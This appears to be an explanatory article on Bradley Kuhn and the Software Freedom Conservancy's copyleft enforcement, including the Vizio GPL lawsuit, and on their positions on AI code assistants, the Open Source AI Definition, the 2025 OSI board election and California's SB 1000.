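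The Software Freedom Conservancy argues that the GPL is a contract as well as a copyright licence, and that people who buy Vizio's products are third-party beneficiaries, people whom the contract is meant to benefit. Sonar's *Will the new judicial ruling in the Vizio lawsuit strengthen the GPL* gives the example of someone who pays a baker to deliver a cake to their mother. If the cake never comes, the mother can sue, although she signed nothing. On this view, Vizio made a deal with the developers whose software it used, and owes its customers the source code. The Conservancy wants the court to order Vizio to hand over the source code, and is not asking for money.

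If that argument succeeds, any customer could sue, and enforcement will no longer depend on finding a developer willing to do so. The software lawyer Luis Villa argued in *Vizio lawsuit part 2* (2024) that the case would make the GPL more complex. Contract law differs between states and countries, so a manufacturer could get different rulings on the same licence in different places.

Vizio first moved the case to a federal court and argued that only copyright law applied. Judge Josephine Staton sent it back to California's courts in May 2022. She reasoned that copyright law lets an owner stop others from copying but gives nobody a right to receive source code. The promise to supply it was an additional obligation that could support a contract claim.

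Vizio then asked the state court to end the case without a trial, quoting Kuhn's earlier statement that "the parties who may enforce are copyright holders (and their designated agents)". Judge Sandy Leal refused on 29 December 2023. According to PPC Land, she found nothing in the licences that excludes claims by third parties, and left the question for trial. The quotation is awkward for Kuhn, who had relied on copyright for most of his career. It helps Vizio less, since Kuhn did not write version 2 and his opinion cannot change what it means. The Foundation, which published version 2, now supports the Conservancy. The Foundation's executive director, Zoë Kooyman, said users should be free to enforce their rights "through any available legal mechanism".

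On 4 December 2025, Judge Leal issued a tentative ruling that Vizio owed the Conservancy the source code (*Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC*, 2025). On 23 December, she decided a narrower question in Vizio's favour. She held that version 2 does not require Vizio to let people reinstall modified software on its televisions while ensuring that the televisions still work. She had tentatively ruled the other way before the hearing, according to Kuhn (2025) in *Watch a hearing in SFC's Vizio Case live right now*.

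Torvalds welcomed the decision. In *GPLv2 affirmation…* (2025), he accused the Conservancy of stretching version 2 to cover installation keys, the secret codes that some devices require before they accept new software. He has kept Linux on version 2 because he thinks the licence should cover software, not hardware. Although he is a critic of lawsuits, he conceded that "at least Vizio did fix their behavior", apparently because of this one. Sandler replied that Vizio's source still didn't comply, and that Linux was only one of 26 copyleft projects on the televisions.

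The Conservancy responded in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) that the judge had rejected a position nobody had taken. This is only partly convincing, because the judge quoted an earlier written answer in which the Conservancy asked for files that would let a skilled person install the program "onto the same device" with all its features. The Conservancy was not demanding that everything on the television, including streaming apps, still work after the change, but it was demanding the ability to reinstall the program. The judge wrote that the source need only be usable "in other applications", which a manufacturer will read as permission to lock its devices.

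After the tentative ruling on the source code, the judge sent both of the Conservancy's contract arguments to trial on 17 February 2026, according to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026). The first argument concerns third-party beneficiaries. The second is that Vizio made the Conservancy a direct offer through a television menu that promised source code on request, and that a Conservancy employee accepted it through customer support. The two sides dispute when the request was made and who made it. The Conservancy must also show that Vizio's breach harmed it, which may be difficult for a charity that isn't claiming a financial loss.

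The trial was first set for 12 January 2026, but an older case needed the courtroom, so the court moved it to 10 August. No verdict or settlement has become public since. In early December the Software Freedom Conservancy still listed the case as ongoing, with a trial in "late 2026", but that entry is dated February, so it doesn't show whether the August trial went ahead. The Conservancy had expected a decision three to six months after the trial ended.

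A win for the Conservancy would matter to other manufacturers, because LG, Samsung and Roku also build their television software on Linux. It could also affect how they make money, because owners with the source code could study the parts that track what they watch. Vizio reported almost $300 million in gross profit from advertising and data in 2022, compared with $15 million from hardware. Gingerich called fears for the industry "overblown", arguing that companies would find it impractical to abandon Linux.

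### Bambu Lab

The Conservancy's accusation against Bambu Lab concerns Bambu Studio, which prepares designs for the company's 3D printers and is derived from software licensed under AGPL version 3. When Kuhn published his advice on incomplete source in May 2026, the Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) recommended it to people following the case. A summer appeal for this and other right-to-repair work raised more than $250,000, some of which went towards a full-time litigation lawyer. In November, Gingerich (2026) wrote in *My Keynote at SeaGL and LLM-gen-AI-assisted Reverse Engineering* that the work on 3D printers was ongoing.

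### The Copyleft Guide

Kuhn has also tried to prevent violations by teaching people how to comply. In the early 2000s the Foundation ran courses on the GPL for lawyers, and Kuhn wrote teaching material for them with Daniel Ravicher, David Turner and others. That material became the core of *Copyleft and the GNU General Public License: A Comprehensive Tutorial and Guide*, usually called the Copyleft Guide. In November 2014 the Conservancy and the Foundation launched copyleft.org to host the guide, with Kuhn as editor-in-chief. Anyone may copy and change the guide under a Creative Commons licence that works like copyleft.

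The first part of the guide explains the GPL and related licences clause by clause, the second gives companies practical advice, and the third describes enforcement cases. Much of the second part comes from a compliance guide that Kuhn, Sandler and Aaron Williamson wrote while working at the Law Center, which published it in 2008. This history helps explain why the Law Center's later accusation of plagiarism was so bitter.

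In its practical part, the Copyleft Guide warns companies about the "build guru", the one employee who knows how to turn the source code into the finished product. If that person leaves, the company may be unable to produce the Corresponding Source even if it wants to. The guide therefore advises companies to write down the build process and keep the scripts with the code. One case study covers a router from ThinkPenguin, a small company that got this right. An investigator buys the router, compiles the source and installs the result on the device, noting small faults. Readers can run the same test on their own products before a customer does.

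## From copyleft to AI: code assistants, training data and "open source AI"

AI code assistants make copyleft harder to enforce because they can reproduce passages of someone else's code without the author's name or the licence. Kuhn became involved with AI because of this problem. In mid-2021 GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, released a test version of Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub had trained Copilot's model on public code, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it could predict how such code continues.

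### The Copilot essay

Kuhn wrote most of his response that summer for a Foundation deadline. The Conservancy published it in February 2022 as *If Software is My Copilot, Who Programmed My Software?* (Kuhn, 2022). GitHub would not list the projects it had used, but it admitted that a copy of the GPL had appeared more than 700,000 times during training. Kuhn took this as confirmation that the training data included copyleft programs.

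GitHub's chief executive at the time, Nat Friedman, had said that training on public data is fair use and that the output belongs to the user. Fair use is the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The closest ruling Kuhn could find was *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which an appeals court let Google copy whole books so that people could search them and see short extracts. Kuhn thought this might protect a search tool that led programmers to public code, which they could then use under its licence. Copilot writes code, so he did not think the ruling settled the question. He also pointed out that fair use is a defence, which a company has to prove in court.

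Kuhn suspected that the trained model was a "work based on" the GPL programs, which would make the model subject to the GPL's conditions too. He conceded that nobody could tell without examining the model, and that only a court could decide. Until one did, he wanted activists to argue that copyleft reached as far as the law might allow. He knew this was awkward for people who dislike strict copyright, but he expected companies to exploit any concession while fully enforcing their own copyrights.

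He was more worried about Copilot's output. Users had shown that it could produce a substantial passage of GPL code and then suggest a licence without copyleft for it. A programmer who accepted both could infringe the GPL without knowing it, and Friedman's statement included no promise to protect anyone from a claim. Kuhn expected the risk to grow as Copilot got better at supplying complete solutions. He advised programmers who wanted to avoid infringement not to use it.

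According to WP Tavern's *Software Freedom Conservancy Calls for GitHub Boycott*, Copilot's defenders replied that GitHub had only let an AI read public code and learn from it. That is a reasonable answer when Copilot's output doesn't resemble any particular existing code, but it doesn't help when Copilot repeats a long passage, since a person who copied the passage from memory could infringe too.

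Kuhn did not object to the technology itself. He imagined a public archive of models that anyone could reproduce, retrain and share, with the models, their training data and the code they produced all under copyleft. He also thought there was time to prepare, because AI usually brings slow change and was unlikely to replace ordinary programming methods quickly. Change came faster than he expected, and by June 2026 the Conservancy was hearing from programmers whose employers had ordered them to use AI for all their work, often under threat of dismissal.

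### Leaving GitHub

The Conservancy had been questioning Microsoft and GitHub since mid-2021. It asked for the legal basis for Friedman's claims and a list of the licences or projects in the training data. It also asked why Microsoft had not trained Copilot on Windows and Office if licences made no difference. GitHub eventually declined to discuss any of this, saying that a conversation "seemed unlikely to alter" the Conservancy's stance.

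In June 2022 GitHub turned Copilot into a paid product. A week later, *Give Up GitHub* (Kuhn and Gingerich 2022) called on all free software developers to leave the site. GitHub had not explained why Copilot wasn't trained on the code for Windows and Office, and Kuhn and Gingerich took this silence to mean that Microsoft valued its own code more than other people's. This is plausible, though Microsoft could also have feared that Copilot would reveal trade secrets, a separate concern from copyright.

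Kuhn and Gingerich already thought free software developers had made themselves dependent on GitHub, a proprietary service. Copilot prompted the Conservancy to stop using GitHub, where it had kept copies of its own code. It also said it would accept new member projects only if they had a long-term plan to leave. Kuhn had reluctantly tolerated members' use of GitHub in 2011, and the Conservancy partly kept to that position by not making existing members move.

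### The committee's ideal system

The Conservancy also set up an expert committee in 2022 to study AI-assisted programming. The members who presented its work in August 2024 were Gingerich, Sandler, former Foundation executive director John Sullivan, and Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist who co-founded the source code archive Software Heritage.

That October the committee published a description of an ideal code assistant, in Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024). LLM stands for large language model, the kind of model behind such assistants. The committee summed up its ideal as "FOSS in, FOSS out, and FOSS throughout":

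- **Training data:** The developer identifies all of it, and anyone can get it on the internet under a free software licence.
- **The system:** The model, its weights (the numbers that training sets) and all the software needed to build it are free as well.
- **Output:** The assistant warns users when it repeats training material and helps them add the right licence notices.
- **Use:** People use the assistant only to write free software.

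The last condition would be hard to enforce through a free software licence, because such licences let people run a program for any purpose. The committee did not propose a licence. It said no existing system met its ideal, and it chose not to write a definition because it thought that listing minimum requirements would mean approving whatever companies already sold.

### The Open Source AI Definition

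Days later OSI released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), which sets out what an AI system must provide to count as open source. Kuhn wrote in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024) that he could no longer tell people that everything OSI called open source gave them all the rights they deserved.

His main objection was that the public cannot reproduce a system if its developer withholds the training data. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) replies in *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition* that training data is not source code. People write the Linux kernel and can reliably rebuild it from its source, whereas a model acquires its abilities during training, a process that even its developers struggle to repeat. OSI says that people who want to modify a model need the software that prepared the data, the training software,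 the resulting parameters and "all legally shareable data".

Kuhn wanted outsiders to be able to repeat the training process, even if the result differed slightly. OSI is right that training the same model twice may be impossible, but his standard doesn't require that. A researcher who wants to know why a model reproduces GPL code also has to see its training data. The word "legally" leaves another large gap, because a developer who trained a model on works it has no right to share can withhold them and still qualify.

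Kuhn also thought the definition came too early. Companies had used free software for at least twelve years before OSI defined open source, and OSI had based that definition on guidelines that Debian, a volunteer project, had written independently. For AI, OSI had only a few recent systems to examine, and according to Kuhn it saw no point in a definition that none of those systems could meet. He thought this favoured the companies that had entered the field first. OSI calls version 1.0 a first step, but Kuhn doubted that OSI could tighten the rules once companies had come to rely on them.

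OSI argued that it needed to act quickly because companies were already using "open source" for their own purposes. Kuhn replied that OSI had never secured a trademark on the term, so no definition would let it stop Meta from calling its Llama models open source. This weakens OSI's argument but does not defeat it, because journalists and governments can use a definition that nobody can enforce.

Kuhn's third complaint was that painters, novelists, actors and musicians had no part in the drafting, even though developers train models on their work. He said software experts, himself included, knew too little about those fields. OSI describes its process as inclusive and says it consulted AI developers, researchers and practitioners, but that list leaves out artists and writers, so the reply does little to address his complaint.

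Kuhn was less certain about what should replace the definition. He called freely licensed, public training data the ideal, but wrote "I truly don't know for sure (yet)" whether it was the only way to respect users' rights. Training compresses data into a table of numbers and loses much of it, so he found the relation between a model and its data more complicated than that between a program and its Corresponding Source. He thought an acceptable compromise might exist and that finding it would take at least a decade. In the meantime, he wanted OSI to republish the definition as "current recommendations", and he announced that he would run for OSI's board to bring this about.

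### The 2025 OSI election

In early 2025, Kuhn stood for an OSI board seat elected by affiliate organisations, and Fontana stood for one elected by individual members. Both wanted OSI to repeal the OSAID, review licences it had already approved, and welcome directors who used only free software for their OSI work. They also wanted to remove what Fontana called a gag order, a clause in the board agreement requiring directors to "support publicly all Board decisions", including those they had opposed.

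After voting closed but before it announced any results, OSI gave the candidates 47 hours to sign the agreement. In *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results* (2025), Kuhn wrote that this contradicted what OSI had told them at an orientation session, where Fontana asked whether losing candidates needed to sign and the chair, Tracy Hinds, said they did not. Kuhn and Fontana returned signed copies with the disputed clause struck out. OSI excluded both of them and a third candidate, Bentley Hensel, who had signed after the deadline.

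Hinds told Open Source Watch, in *Open Source Initiative Election*, that the two had refused to sign the agreement and had therefore "decided to make themselves ineligible". She said the agreement was five years old and no earlier candidate had announced that they would not sign it. OSI's executive director, Stefano Maffulli, added that the two had returned a different version from the one everyone else had signed. Kuhn accused OSI of tampering with the ballots.

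OSI's board makes the final appointments and can treat the votes as advice, so it was entitled to insist on its own agreement. But its critics also have a point, because OSI removed candidates people had already voted for. It did so before counting the votes, so the published results do not show whether Kuhn or Fontana would have won. Affiliates cast only 48 ballots, and their seats went to Ruth Suehle and Carlo Piana, who had helped write the OSAID. McCoy Smith won the individual members' seat. Kuhn also complained that OSI had misstated how many seats were open, and a participant in the OSI forum thread *OSI's board of directors in 2025* agreed that this could have affected the election's fairness.

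OSI conceded part of the argument about timing in an April update to *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025), saying that it should have checked candidates' eligibility before voting began and that future candidates would sign an agreement when nominated. It then paused its 2026 election to rethink how it chooses directors. The campaign has not changed the definition, and OSI's website still presented version 1.0 in May 2026.

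### Recommendations for using code assistants

By late 2025 the Conservancy had decided that banning AI-generated code could not be free software's only strategy, according to its *Facing LLM-gen-AI in FOSS* (2026). That November it formed a second committee of staff and volunteers, including Kuhn. On 18 June 2026 it announced the resulting *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*. The 14 recommendations are a collective text, and the Conservancy describes them as voluntary best practices. It considers the most important one to be that the community should support people who reject these systems altogether.

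Suppose a programmer uses an assistant to fix a bug in BusyBox. Under the recommendations, she should understand the fix before submitting it and state which assistant and version she used and how it helped. This information should go into the project's change history in machine-readable form. She should also save and archive her prompts and notes as if they were part of the Corresponding Source. Later developers could then see her requests to the assistant as well as its output.

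Her fix has to carry BusyBox's licence, because the assistant worked from BusyBox's code. For new programs, the Conservancy recommends copyleft as the safest choice, since developers trained every widely used assistant on copyleft code and courts will need years to rule on the consequences. This advice is easy for a programmer to follow, but it may be less effective than it appears, because a copyleft licence depends on copyright. If a court found that nobody owns the copyright in an assistant's output, the licence on that output would bind no one.

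Disclosure depends on contributors' honesty. When someone asked how a project could know that a contributor had used AI, Kuhn said the committee had discussed this at length and that software for detecting code written with AI was on his to-do list.

In its most contested recommendation, the Conservancy calls the use of proprietary assistants "an appropriate strategic compromise" when they can massively speed up improvements to free software, although it "detests" proprietary tools. It also asks people with the necessary skills to make building freer assistants a high priority.

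### Has Kuhn changed his position?

In 2022 Kuhn told programmers not to use Copilot if they wanted to avoid infringement. In March 2025 he refused to sign OSI's agreement through DocuSign, a proprietary service, because he would not use proprietary software for his volunteer work on free software. He emailed the document instead.

Two weeks before the recommendations came out, he defended a more flexible rule in Kuhn (2026), *Ethical and Moral Considerations in Proprietary Software Usage*. He argued that writing proprietary software is far worse than using it, because the writer harms everyone who runs the program, while a user who doesn't encourage others to join him harms only himself. He concluded, to his own surprise, that a developer may even have a duty to use a proprietary tool if doing so gives many people free software sooner.

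His main evidence was the GNU Project, which Stallman started in the 1980s to build a free operating system. Its contributors wrote the text editor GNU Emacs on proprietary Unix systems and used proprietary compilers to build their own compiler, GCC. Kuhn thought that avoiding all proprietary software would have taken three to five people about a decade of full-time work before anyone else could benefit. He also described a compromise of his own. In November 2025 he bought a faster laptop, and 77.5% of the packages in its built-in start-up software were proprietary.

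The essay does not mention AI, but Kuhn cited it when he defended the recommendations in replies to the Conservancy's announcement on the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media sites. It shows that accepting a proprietary tool can fit his older principles, but it doesn't address his 2022 objection that Copilot might put other people's copyleft code into a user's program. The compilers that GNU contributors used posed no comparable problem. Those contributors were also building a replacement for the tool they used, while most people who use a code assistant to fix a bug are not building a free assistant.

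Kuhn's practical advice has changed a good deal, but he has kept much of the reasoning behind it. He still wants copyleft on the output and still regards the legal effect of training as unsettled.

Many of the replies were hostile. One critic compared AI output to clip art with a doubtful licence, which no free software project would accept. Another asked how the Conservancy could call the legal questions open and still tell developers to go ahead. The Conservancy answers that copyleft is the safest choice while courts decide. This reduces the risk for code that ends up under a compatible licence but doesn't eliminate the risk.

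Others objected on broader grounds, including energy and water use, exploited labour and the power of a few companies. One wrote that a person who uses a MacBook mostly harms himself, whereas using an LLM "harms us all". In reply to a similar objection, Kuhn said that proprietary software also affects the people around its users, for example through document formats that only one program can edit properly. He was right, but this undercuts his essay, which had treated the harm of use as falling mostly on the user.

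Kuhn's broader defence was that copyleft had always used "the tools of the oppressor against the oppressor", since it turns copyright against the companies that benefit from it most. The comparison with proprietary AI assistants is limited, because the law gives every author a copyright that no company can take back, while an assistant's owner can raise its price or withdraw it.

The critics also disliked the advice not to "shun" contributors who use AI. Kuhn explained that projects could still reject AI-generated code, even with an automatic reply, as long as they were polite. He compared harsh treatment of AI users to the way free software activists had once treated Microsoft and Apple users, and he thought that earlier treatment had lost the movement supporters.

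### SB 1000

Two weeks later Kuhn was arguing about free software licences and AI in the California legislature. The state's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, requires providers of generative AI to embed hidden markings in the images, video and audio their systems produce, so that people can check where it came from. The act does not cover text. Under the original wording of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, a provider that knew a licensee had disabled the markings had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. SB 1000, a bill to amend the act, at first shortened this to 72 hours and required the licensee to stop using or sharing the system, including any modified version.

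GitHub joined Mozilla, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs in June to ask for changes. It argued that open source licences are perpetual and irrevocable so that developers can safely build on one another's work. A duty to revoke them, it said, would create uncertainty for everyone downstream. GitHub also considered the duty unnecessary because the law already applied directly to developers who modify and deploy these systems. It proposed that providers only have to notify the people who use their systems.

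Kuhn replied in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (2026) that no widely used generative AI system was free software, and that GitHub had not named one that the bill would block. He was right by the committee's 2024 standard, but developers do release model weights under irrevocable licences, whether or not they publish the training data. The bill also removed a threshold of one million monthly users, so it would apply to an individual who published a modified image model, as *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* pointed out that August.

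Kuhn also argued that permissive licences let a distributor add terms, so a company could add the ones California required. Section 12 of GPL version 3 already bars anyone who cannot satisfy both the GPL and another legal obligation from distributing the program at all. Nor did Kuhn consider termination a foreign idea, because the GPL has its own termination clause.

These arguments show that the GPL resolves such a conflict by requiring people to stop distributing the program, which is the kind of disruption GitHub feared. A reply to the Conservancy's post also pointed out that open source licences allow people to modify a program, so a licensee who removes the markings has not violated the licence, and the provider has no grounds to end it. Kuhn suggested that an addition to section 7 of the GPL could solve the problem if a court rejected his analysis. That would mean changing the licence,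 because a provider who attached such a term today would risk adding the kind of "further restriction" that Kuhn says recipients may remove.

WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works on video evidence, found the Conservancy's analysis persuasive and asked the legislature to keep the termination rule. The group argued that without the rule, a licensee could remove the markings and face no consequences.

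SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect at once, but it does not require providers to terminate licences. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a provider that learns of a violation has 72 hours to either end the licensee's authorisation or send a notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to restore compliance or stop using and sharing the system, and must report which it did. If it does neither or fails to report, the provider must inform the state Attorney General. GitHub's coalition got much of what it had asked for, because a provider can meet its duty without revoking an open source licence.
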